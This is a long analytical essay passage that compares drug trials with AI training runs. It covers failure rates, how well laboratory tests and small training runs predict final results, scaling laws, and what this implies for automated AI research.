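The best-known examples of possibly disappointing training runs are GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception, partly because it cost far more to use than other models. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training, and then postponed its release, reportedly because the improvement was too small. Neither company has published what it expected from its model, so outsiders can't tell how far either model fell short.

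GPT-4.5 also shows how hard it is to define a failed run. Before a Phase III trial starts, researchers fix the outcome that will count as success, and a regulator later decides whether to approve the drug. Models have no such standard, and a developer can still release a weak one, sell it at a lower price or use it only internally.

Companies have sometimes withheld a finished model because they thought it was dangerous. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, but released it that November. A developer can also train the model further or restrict who can use it, so this kind of failure is often temporary.

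Nobody has published a failure rate for final training runs. Calculating one would require knowing how many runs companies started and what they hoped to get from each, and companies disclose neither. They can also keep an abandoned run secret. Drug companies withhold much too, but many trials appear in public registries before the results are known, so Schuhmacher and colleagues could count drugs that never reached the market.

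Choosing candidates perfectly before the last stage could multiply that stage's output by at most 1/*q*, where *q* is again the share of candidates that succeed there. By Citeline's figures, this limit is about 2 for Phase III and the regulator's review, and about 15 for human trials as a whole, assuming that researchers could find enough good candidates to fill every trial. There is no exact rate for final training runs, but if nine in ten produced a model worth releasing (an invented figure), the limit would be only 1.1. Automated researchers would then gain little by preventing failed runs, and much more by making the model from each run better.

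### What is left after a failure

When a drug fails in Phase III, the company usually drops it. By then the company has spent about $339 million on trials, and nearly seven years on average have passed since the start of Phase I. An improved version of the molecule would have to start again as a new drug.

Even when a drug fails, researchers have learned how it behaves in people. A company may repurpose the drug for another disease, but this requires new trials to find out whether it works. Other companies often learn less from the failure than they could. Carpenter and colleagues found published results for only 40% of the failed drugs.

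A wasted training run could cost about as much as a failed trial. The final run for GPT-4.5 cost around $370 million, by the estimate in the previous section. But it took months rather than years, and a developer can usually keep some of what it paid for.

Developers can change a training run partway through. Meta adjusted Llama 3's data mix during pretraining, adding more mathematics and non-English text and using less of the data it had found to be low quality. The K2-Horizon team made a bigger change after 7.05 trillion tokens, almost half of pretraining, when it switched its largest model to a new data mix and continued training from the existing parameters.

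Developers can also repair a model after pretraining. Long training on extended tasks made K2-Horizon's small models prone to repeating themselves endlessly, so the team collected examples and used them in a brief extra stage of training to discourage the repetition. Earlier, partway through training, the score of one of these models, with 3.7 billion parameters, had fallen by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, without any jump in the loss. The score had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. If the team had judged the model by the low score alone, it might have abandoned a good run.

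A model can be useful even if nobody releases it. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning this way. Meta used intermediate versions of Llama 3 to write training examples for later ones. A model typically produced 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a second model picked the best. A company with a large but disappointing model could likewise use it to improve smaller ones.

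More training can't easily change a model's basic structure, so a bad choice of structure may mean starting again. Even if the company rescues the model, it can't get back the months of chip time the run used. If compute is the scarce input, that time is the main loss from a failure.

### Many changes in one run

In a Phase III trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so if the groups are large enough and one does better, the drug is very likely the reason.

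A final training run has no comparison group, so developers can't easily tell which of its many changes helped. DeepSeek-V3 kept two designs from the previous model, V2, but it also used a new way of spreading work across the parts of the model, was trained to predict several tokens at once, and did much of its arithmetic at lower precision than usual. DeepSeek tested several of the new methods separately in ablations, which compare models trained with and without a particular change. It used smaller models for these because repeating the full run without each change would have been too expensive.

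To measure what each of ten changes contributes at full size, a developer would need at least 11 runs, one with all the changes and ten that each leave one out. At $370 million per run, this would cost about $4.1 billion, most of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Even then, the developer wouldn't know how every pair of changes interacts. Testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs.

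The K2-Horizon logs contain a good example of how bundling changes makes it hard to tell what each one did. The largest model needed 29 rollbacks in the first 210,000 steps of pretraining, but only 11 in the next 240,000. Between these two phases, the team changed the data mix and reset the optimizer. Training might have become more stable because of either change or simply with time, and we can't tell which from this run.

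Bundling many changes into one final training run also has a large advantage. The run can still produce a better model if several of the changes are useless, whereas a drug trial fails if the drug doesn't work.

The danger is a change that ruins the run. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others (again an invented figure). With ten changes, the chance that at least one ruins the run is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If smaller tests caught nine in ten harmful changes, the risk would fall to about 2%. Developers therefore have good reason to spend heavily on tests before the final run, even if that run seldom fails.

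## How well laboratory tests predict results in patients

Drug researchers can test far more compounds than they used to. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods raised the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. Automated screening has since cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein to about a tenth. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite these figures and ask why such gains haven't led to more drugs per dollar. They argue that the choice of candidates depends much more on how closely a test tracks results in patients than on how many compounds it can handle.

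### A model of selection

In Scannell and Bosley's model, every drug candidate has a true clinical value, meaning how well it would do in patients. A laboratory test gives each candidate a score, and researchers advance those that score above a threshold. A candidate succeeds if its true value is above another threshold, which is higher when regulators are stricter or existing drugs are better.

The test's predictive validity, *r*, is the correlation between scores and true values across all candidates. If *r* is 1, the scores rank the candidates perfectly, and if it is 0, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. The main version of the model assumes that scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution, so each forms a bell curve and *r* alone determines how they are related.

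A laboratory that can test more candidates can also be more selective. Advancing only the top thousandth means testing about a thousand candidates for each one advanced. The important measure is the positive predictive value, which is the share of advanced candidates that would succeed in patients.

Scannell and Bosley calculated this share for cases where one in 100 candidates is good enough and cases where only one in 100,000 is. For much of the range they examined, raising *r* by 0.1 increased the share more than testing ten times as many candidates. They conclude that a change of 0.1 can offset a 100-fold change in the number of candidates tested. Testing more candidates helped a lot when *r* was high, but hardly at all when it was very low.

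Adding further tests doesn't easily make up for a low *r*. In one of the paper's examples, researchers had to screen 14 candidates for each good one they found using a single test with an *r* of 0.9, compared with 33 using two successive tests at 0.7 and 70 using three at 0.6. A second test can make the selection worse if it mostly agrees with the first and poorly predicts results in patients.

### A worked example

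A simpler version of the model shows why *r* matters so much. Suppose researchers advance only the top scorer, and measure both scores and true values in standard deviations above the average candidate. A candidate with score *y* then has an expected true value of *r* × *y*. If the researchers test *N* candidates,

expected true value of the top scorer = *r* × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

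For 10,000 candidates, *m* is about 3.85. The top scorer's expected true value is therefore 1.54 if *r* is 0.4, and 1.93 if *r* is 0.5. To reach 1.93 with an *r* of 0.4, the researchers would need an *m* of about 4.8, which means screening about 800,000 candidates, 80 times as many.

| *r* | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
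| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.89 |

The maximum grows slowly because extreme values on a bell curve quickly become very rare. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises it by only 26%. Raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the top scorer's expected result in patients by about as much. Researchers can expect to find a slightly better candidate among 100 with an *r* of 0.8 than among a million with an *r* of 0.4.

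A company cares whether a drug is good enough, which isn't quite the same as caring about its expected value. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) works through a case where one candidate in 1,000 is good enough. If researchers screen 10,000 candidates for each one they advance, raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of advanced candidates that are good enough, from 5% to 10%. Without a better test, the same improvement would require screening about 40 times as many candidates. This is less than the factor of 80 above because true values vary more around their expected value when *r* is lower, so a candidate has a better chance of exceeding a high threshold by luck.

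The 2022 paper also estimates that, for a typical large company, raising the combined *r* of all the work before Phase I from 0.5 to 0.6 would be worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug it launches. The estimate depends on many assumptions about costs and profits. Scannell has a commercial interest in the subject, since his consulting firm's clients include companies that sell screening and disease models.

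### Antibiotics in the 1930s and 1990s

The history of antibiotics fits the model well. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested dyes, probably no more than several hundred, on bacterial cultures and infected mice. One dye had no effect on bacteria in a dish but protected the mice, because the body converts it into the active substance. This led to Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind.

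By 1995 companies had moved to screening huge collections of compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, with up to 500,000 compounds each, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Scannell and colleagues think the main reason is that a compound that blocks an isolated protein well may still fail to get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium may pump it out.

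They illustrate the difference by assuming an *r* of 0.8 for Domagk's tests and 0.2 for the later ones. By the formula above, the best of 200 compounds would have an expected true value of 2.2, and the best of ten million only 1.1. But nobody has measured either *r*. The later companies also had a harder task, because they wanted drugs that work against many kinds of bacteria, and their collections contained few compounds of the sort that make good antibiotics.

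### Where laboratory models predict well

Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal model. Researchers remove a female rat's ovaries, and the rat loses bone much as women do after menopause. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. The rat model is probably not the only reason, since drugs in Phase III have already been through two phases of human trials.

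Even so, only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Teslo blames the Phase III trials, which follow patients for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. A better early test makes a trial more likely to succeed, but companies may still decide the trial is too expensive to run.

Researchers identified the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cell cultures, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. A decade later, scientists created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves reliably inside cells. Replicons leave out parts of the real virus but include the machinery drugs have to block. Scannell and colleagues explain that researchers used replicon tests to develop all of the first drugs that attack the virus directly, which now cure most patients.

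Scannell and Bosley suspect that successes like these make the remaining work harder. Once a good model has led to good drugs, companies have less reason to keep working on that disease. They move on to diseases with poor models, and keep using those models because they are the best available. The average *r* could then fall even while laboratory methods improve, which might explain part of the long decline in new drugs per dollar. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has tracked *r* over time.

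### Where animal tests predict badly

Stroke is the best-known case of laboratory tests poorly predicting results in patients. A 2007 review that Scannell and colleagues quote counted 97 drugs that had shown some effect in animal models of stroke and then gone into human trials. Only aspirin and alteplase, which dissolves clots, had clearly worked.

Some of the reasons animal results fail to carry over to patients are biological. White matter makes up less than 10% of a rat's brain but about half of a human's. Other reasons come from how researchers ran the experiments. In animal studies of the drug tirilazad, treatment typically began 10 minutes after the stroke, but in the human trials that failed, it typically began after 5 hours. Alteplase works when given up to about 3 hours after a stroke in mice and about 4.5 hours in people, so animal tests can be informative when researchers design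 them to resemble real treatment.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 studies of acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rodents and other small animals. Of the 83 drugs with enough clinical information to classify, only three (3.6%) had won approval as the first of their kind for the injury in question. Of the other 80, 15 had clearly failed in patients, 29 had won approval for a different use, and many of the rest were still experimental. The quality of the animal studies was poor. Only 18% clearly assigned animals to treatments by an adequate random method, and only 34% clearly kept the people judging the results from knowing which animals had received the drug.

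One widely reported figure, 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, seems to contradict all this. It comes from *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), which compared how often each treatment had positive results in animal studies and in human studies, then pooled the ratios.

But such a ratio can be high even if the animal tests are useless for choosing between treatments. Suppose every treatment had positive results in 79% of its animal studies and 68% of its human studies. The ratio would be 0.86, but *r* would be undefined because neither percentage would vary between treatments. The ratio was higher for circulatory diseases, including stroke, than for cancer (0.88 compared with 0.66), but a smaller share of the treatments had won approval. Among treatments first tried in animals at least ten years earlier, 1% of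 those for circulatory diseases had been approved, compared with 20% of those for cancer.

The approval rates don't measure *r* either, because half of the treatments never reached a human study, sometimes perhaps for lack of money or interest. Direct comparisons of animal and human results are scarce. *Animal to human translation*, a review of reported concordance rates, covered 121 publications, but only 16 were about efficacy or translation in general. One of these compared six treatments in animals and people, and the results agreed for three.

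### Evidence from human genetics

Genetic studies can give information about a drug target directly from people. For example, if people with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein might prevent that disease in others.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as programmes without it. The factor was 3.7 when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause. The advantage appeared mostly in Phases II and III, where researchers test whether a drug works.

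About 5% of the programmes in trials had genetic support. If the factor of 2.6 also holds for the Citeline data in the previous section, where the likelihood of approval was 6.7%, the likelihood would be about 16% with genetic support and 6% without. Even with support, about five out of six programmes would fail.

Most of the genetic evidence emerged after the drug programmes had begun, so the higher success rate is unlikely to come from companies putting more effort into the drugs with genetic support. But the timing also means few companies had chosen their targets because of such evidence. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a 2023 review, points out that earlier estimates of this kind leave unclear how much companies would gain by choosing targets this way.

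A link between a gene and a disease is also far from enough to find a drug. Minikel and colleagues found that 19 genes had Mendelian evidence linking them to type 2 diabetes, and four of these (21%) were targets of drugs on the market. Before 2020, large studies of common genetic variants had linked 217 genes to the disease, but only one of these was the target of a marketed drug and lacked Mendelian evidence. Many of the remaining genes may still prove useful, since drug development takes so long. Others may encode proteins that are very hard to affect with a drug.

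The savings could still be considerable. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* cites a forecast that raising the share of drug candidates with genetic support from 15% to 50% would cut direct R&D costs per launched drug by about 22%, give or take 13 percentage points. The forecast assumes that genetic support doubles the chance of success, so using the newer estimate of 2.6 times would make the saving larger.

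### Why *r* is hard to measure

The model's most serious problem is that researchers can rarely measure its main quantity, *r*. To calculate it, they would need patient results from a representative sample of candidates, including some that scored badly. But they give people only the candidates that scored well, so they don't learn how many good drugs they rejected.

Advancing only the top scorers also distorts the data companies have. Suppose a test has an *r* of 0.5 and researchers advance the top 1% of scorers. Among those candidates, the correlation between scores and true values is only about 0.18, because their scores are so similar. A company that looked only at its own clinical candidates could easily conclude that a fairly good test was almost worthless. It would also need results for hundreds of candidates to distinguish an *r* of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence, and few companies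 have that many in one disease.

Scannell and colleagues propose some partial solutions. If many drugs for a disease have already been tested in human trials, researchers can run those drugs through a laboratory test and check whether it ranks them correctly. Otherwise, experts can score an animal model on how closely it matches the human disease and how closely the experiments resemble real treatment. For Alzheimer's disease, Scannell and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several weeks to set up the criteria and another week or two to assess each model. These assessments are partly subjective, but companies often make large decisions with no information about predictive validity.

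The model also simplifies a great deal. It treats *r* as one number for a test, although a test may work well for one group of drugs and badly for another. Cancer researchers, for instance, long relied on fast-growing cells, and the drugs they found worked best against rare, fast-growing cancers. The model also assumes a normal distribution. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. The results also depend on good candidates being rare, so they are less relevant once drugs are in human trials.

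The model shows that a small fall in *r* could have cancelled out huge gains in screening, but it doesn't show that this happened. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an article in a biotech investor's newsletter, The Century of Biology, attributes the fall in drugs per dollar mainly to the rising cost of trials. Both explanations may be partly right, since a company that pays more for each trial also loses more when a bad candidate reaches one.

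### What automation can gain

The formula also shows how much automated testing is worth. If automation raises the number of candidates from *N* to *kN*, the expected true value of the top scorer rises by

*r* × (*m*(*kN*) − *m*(*N*))

The gain from testing more candidates is proportional to *r*, the correlation between laboratory scores and results in patients. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises the top scorer's expected result in patients by 0.2 standard deviations if *r* is 0.2, and by 0.8 if *r* is 0.8. The improvement in the success rate depends even more on *r*. If one candidate in 1,000 is good enough, the chance that the top scorer is one of them rises from about 0.9% to 1.5% when *r* is 0.2, and from about half to 90% when *r* is 0.8.

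Automation could also raise *r*. Random error is one reason for a low *r*, and Scannell and colleagues note that some tests, when repeated, correlate with their own earlier results at less than 0.7. Published findings can be unreliable too. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, in which researchers confirmed the main findings of only six.

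Suppose a test has an *r* of 0.4 and repeat measurements correlate at 0.5. If the errors are independent, averaging four measurements of each candidate raises *r* to 0.51. A laboratory that can run 10,000 tests would do better to test 2,500 candidates four times each than 10,000 candidates once, because the expected true value of the top-scoring candidate would be 1.77 standard deviations above the average instead of 1.54. But repetition can't correct for the differences between rats and people, which account for nearly all the remaining error after enough repeats.

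The third premise of the bottleneck argument, that early tests predict the last stage poorly, is therefore truer of some tests than others. The better a drug screen or small training run predicts results in the last stage, the more useful it is to automate.

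## How well small training runs predict large ones

A small language model can have the same design as a large one and learn from the same text. Developers can train models of several sizes and see how the results change with size. Drug researchers can't do anything similar, because no series of animals leads gradually from rats to people. Small training runs should therefore predict large ones better than animal tests predict human trials, and for some questions they clearly do.

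### Fitting a scaling law

The most widely used scaling law is

*L*(*p*, *d*) = ε + ζ/*p*^ι + η/*d*^κ

*L* is the model's loss on held-out text, *p* is its number of parameters and *d* is the number of tokens it trains on. The constant ε is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The term ζ/*p*^ι is the extra loss from too few parameters, and η/*d*^κ is the extra loss from too little training text. The constants ζ and η scale these two terms, and the exponents ι and κ set how quickly they shrink as *p* and *d* grow.

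DeepMind researchers fitted a well-known version, usually called the Chinchilla law, in 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives its constants as ε = 1.69, ζ = 406.4, ι = 0.34, η = 410.7 and κ = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. With ten times as many of both, it is 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13. The larger model takes a hundred times the compute to train and has about half the reducible loss, which is the part above 1.69.

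Researchers usually fit such a law to a "ladder" of models of increasing size, often training each size on several amounts of text. Once they have the five constants, they predict the loss of the large model they want to build by inserting its *p* and *d*. They can check the method by leaving out of the fit the largest model they can afford to train, then comparing its actual loss with the prediction.

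Every model on the ladder also needs suitable hyperparameters. If the learning rate suits the small models but not the larger ones, the fitted law will reflect bad tuning as well as size. One solution is to find the best learning rate at each size and extrapolate that too. Gundlach's group tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, estimated the best one for each size and fitted a power law to those estimates.

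Another solution, from 2021–22, is maximal update parametrization. It scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate with the width of the network, so that a training step changes the network's internal signals by about the same amount at any width. The best learning rate then stays nearly constant as the network gets wider. Developers can therefore tune a small model thoroughly and reuse its settings in a large one, which would take far too much compute to tune the same way.

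Researchers across the field have also drawn wrong conclusions from small runs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to add parameters and much less to add text. The Chinchilla study found that both should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the difference to details that matter mainly in small models, such as whether to count the parameters that represent individual tokens.

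Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer following the 2020 advice would need if the Chinchilla law is right. Their formula gives 1.2 times as much as necessary for a run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10²², and about 130 times as much at 10²⁶. The last figure is hypothetical because developers stopped following the advice long before runs reached that size, but 10²⁶ is roughly the size of the largest current runs, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. A mistake that is almost impossible to notice in small runs can therefore waste nearly all the compute in a frontier run.

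### Careful tuning of very small models

After such experiences, many researchers concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are too small to give reliable scaling laws. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem was instead poor tuning. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 and 134 million, and tested them at 268 million.

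The result depended mainly on how many hyperparameter settings were tried at each size. With 4 settings, no law was visible. With 16, the losses were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law clearly appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared. The researchers counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable law each time. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error on the test model by 98%, but a rough law was still recognisable without it.

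Small models need so much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 73% chance of including such a setting at the larger size but only a 28% chance at the smaller one, where it takes 16 tries to reach 73%. Fitting an accurate scaling law requires settings much closer to the best than this, which takes many more tries.

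Very small models take little compute to train. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as over 60,000 runs at 4 million. Training hundreds of tiny models is tedious for people, but automated researchers could do it easily.

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on an old question about where to put normalization layers in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. These layers keep the signals inside the network at a steady scale. In the original 2017 design, they came after each main block of computation ("post-norm"), but in most later models they come before it ("pre-norm"). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

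The researchers trained 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models at three sizes, using about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters. Pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster with size over the range they tested. However, when they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted laws predicted that post-norm would do better at sizes beyond that range. When they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm because it did better at sizes near those tested, where the laws are most reliable, and because a design is of little use if nobody can tune it.

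This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which answer the field had accepted. A stronger test would use small models to answer an open question, then train large ones to check it.

The disagreement over post-norm illustrates why they advise against relying on extrapolated numbers. They fitted several laws to separate samples of small runs. The laws' predictions agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales. For very large models, the terms for parameters and text become small, so the prediction depends mostly on ε, which is hard to estimate from small models.

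Even fits to much larger models have this problem. Gundlach and colleagues note that two groups used the same Chinchilla data to estimate ε, the lowest loss possible for a model of any size, and got 1.69 and 1.8. The first fit predicts that a model that makes the best use of 10²⁶ operations would have a loss of about 1.80, which is already about the lowest possible under the second fit.

Frontier models also have far more than 268 million parameters; DeepSeek-V3 has about 2,500 times as many. Training a 268-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a run of 10²⁶ operations is roughly 12 million times as large. Going from 34 to 268 million parameters, as Lourie's group did, increases compute only about 60-fold. Developers wouldn't jump from 268 million parameters to the frontier in one step, but the intermediate runs make their experiments expensive.

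### Choosing between datasets

These small experiments work best for questions about model design. If the training data stay the same, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when their designs differ, so researchers can compare designs by loss without predicting any particular ability. This no longer holds when they change the data. A model trained mostly on textbooks may be worse at predicting ordinary web pages but better at answering science questions.

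For this reason, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared datasets in *DataDecide* by how well the resulting models answered questions. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeated every run with three random starting points. In about 80% of dataset pairs, the dataset that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion.

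This can be converted into the predictive validity *r* of the previous section, the correlation between early and late results. If both sets of results follow a joint normal distribution,

share of pairs ranked correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A share of 80% corresponds to an *r* of about 0.81. An *r* of 0.4 would give 63%, and guessing gives 50%. By this measure the small runs were very good tests, about as good as Scannell and colleagues assumed Domagk's mice were. Some of the errors probably mattered little, because a small run is most likely to misjudge datasets that are almost equally good.

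But the small models were only about seven times smaller than the large ones, and each took about 2% of the compute. Developers of frontier models have to predict across a much larger gap. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size.

The success rate also varied widely between tests. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the large runs. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave almost no useful rankings until the researchers used partly trained versions of the large models. On several tests, measuring the probability a model gave to the right answer worked better than counting its right answers. With this change, the researchers could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the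 time on five tests, two of them about writing code, using 0.01% of the compute.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied why small models rank datasets correctly more often on some tests than on others. They defined a test's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. They defined its noise as how much a single model's score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints, also relative to the average. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted well whether small models would rank datasets correctly, but the ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation between tests.

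Researchers can improve this ratio without training more models. Heineman and colleagues got better predictions by averaging scores over several checkpoints and by dropping the noisiest parts of a test, even when this left fewer than half of the questions. Averaging reduces noise in the same way as repeating a laboratory measurement, except that the checkpoints already exist.

Comparisons between small runs can also depend on the learning rate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that even a slight change in it can reverse which dataset looks better. So a developer who compares datasets at one fixed setting may only be learning which dataset suits that setting. As a remedy, the paper proposes training the small models with very low learning rates.

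Predicting how well a large model will do at a task is even harder than choosing between two datasets. An earlier paper led by Lourie, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), found that only 39% of the tasks it examined improved predictably with scale. On the others, performance sometimes jumped suddenly, got worse before it got better, or followed no clear trend. The same task could also scale predictably in one laboratory's set-up but not in another's.

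A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a law relating a model's loss to this average, and left individual tasks to future work. Developers can therefore have a fairly good idea of how capable a large model will be overall without knowing whether it will be able to do a particular task they care about.

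The difficulty with data matters a great deal if most of the gains come from data. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on a podcast's website, describes an experiment that combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

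But the 12-fold gain came from small runs and may not carry over to large ones. Dwarkesh suggests that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little room for useless text, while large ones can absorb almost anything. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If this is right, a laboratory that relied on small runs would throw away text that its large models could use.

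### Advantages that shrink or reverse

Most developers use an optimizer called AdamW to adjust a model's parameters during training, and papers often claim that a new optimizer reaches the same loss up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer carefully.

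The best alternative optimizers trained the smallest models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but the largest only 1.1 times as fast. Many claims of larger speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe made AdamW twice as fast. Like the animal studies that didn't assign treatments at random, such comparisons can make a useless candidate look promising.

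If the advantage kept falling at the same rate, it would disappear at about 2.5 billion parameters. But Wen and colleagues point out that the developer of Kimi K2, a far larger model, used a version of Muon, one of these optimizers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that optimizers of this type keep their advantage if researchers transfer hyperparameters properly between model sizes. So the decline, too, may be partly due to tuning.

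Small tests can also go wrong in ways unrelated to size. Wen's group found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training, when the learning rate falls, so researchers who stop both runs early to save money could pick the wrong one. Muon performed best when models trained on little text for their size, but other optimizers overtook it with eight times as much text. A rival study ranked the optimizers differently, and Wen's group attributes the difference largely to how much text the models processed before each update.

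A change that hurts a small training run can help a large one. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to recommend films. Adding each film's genre to the model's input made its recommendations worse with little training data but clearly better with the full amount, so anyone who ran only the small test would have rejected a good idea.

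The reversal was nonetheless predictable. Results with and without genres each followed a power law, but with different constants, so the two curves crossed. Chen and colleagues' method is to train models at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of full scale, fit a curve to the results and estimate the probability that a change will help at full scale. They applied it to more than 40 changes in three families of recommendation models and report that it distinguished useful changes from useless ones.

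Their method extrapolates only a short way, and its small runs use a lot of compute. If both the model and the data shrink, the five small runs use 55% as much compute as the full run. If only the data shrink, as in the film example, five such runs would use one and a half times as much as the full run. A developer of frontier models would have to extrapolate much further from runs that use much less compute. The method also depends on assuming the right shape of curve, and that assumption failed when the researchers added genres to the input of a model with only half a billion parameters, which they suspect was too small to make use of the longer input.

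### Gains that grow with scale

The most useful evidence for a sceptic concerns improvements whose advantage grows with compute. According to a frequently cited estimate, algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed inventions from small models one at a time to find out which ones produced this gain. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and adding published estimates for those they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100-fold.

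They think most of the missing progress comes from improvements that help more as models grow. The most important is the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer. They trained both designs at many sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each:

transformer: 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

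The transformer's loss falls faster with compute because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal implies that an LSTM trained with *C* operations uses roughly 0.00024 × *C*^0.28 times as much compute as the transformer needs.

| Compute used by the LSTM | Compute saved by the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | about 7-fold |
| 10¹⁹ operations | about 50-fold |
| 10²² operations | about 340-fold |

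The advantage grows about sevenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. Progress at the frontier can therefore look fast even if nobody invents anything, because developers get more out of existing ideas as their runs grow.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise the result as algorithmic progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates compound to 58-fold and about 9,500-fold. The latest version of Gundlach's paper gives a lower frontier figure of 3,360-fold over the 11 years, or about 2.1-fold a year.

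All the frontier figures are very uncertain because they are extrapolated from tiny models across many orders of magnitude, which Lourie's group warns against. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The experiments also don't cover reinforcement learning or any invention after 2023. On the other hand, the figures may understate how much depends on scale. Gundlach's group assumes that "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token, give a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, reaching 7-fold or 20-fold.

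If the pattern is real, it makes AI development more like drug development. An invention that saves 10% in a small run is easy to mistake for random variation or slightly better tuning, even if it would save 90% at the frontier. Researchers might drop it, just as a modern screen would have missed Domagk's dye. They would need large runs to find out which ideas are valuable as well as to benefit from them. A million automated researchers with access only to small runs could miss the most important ideas.

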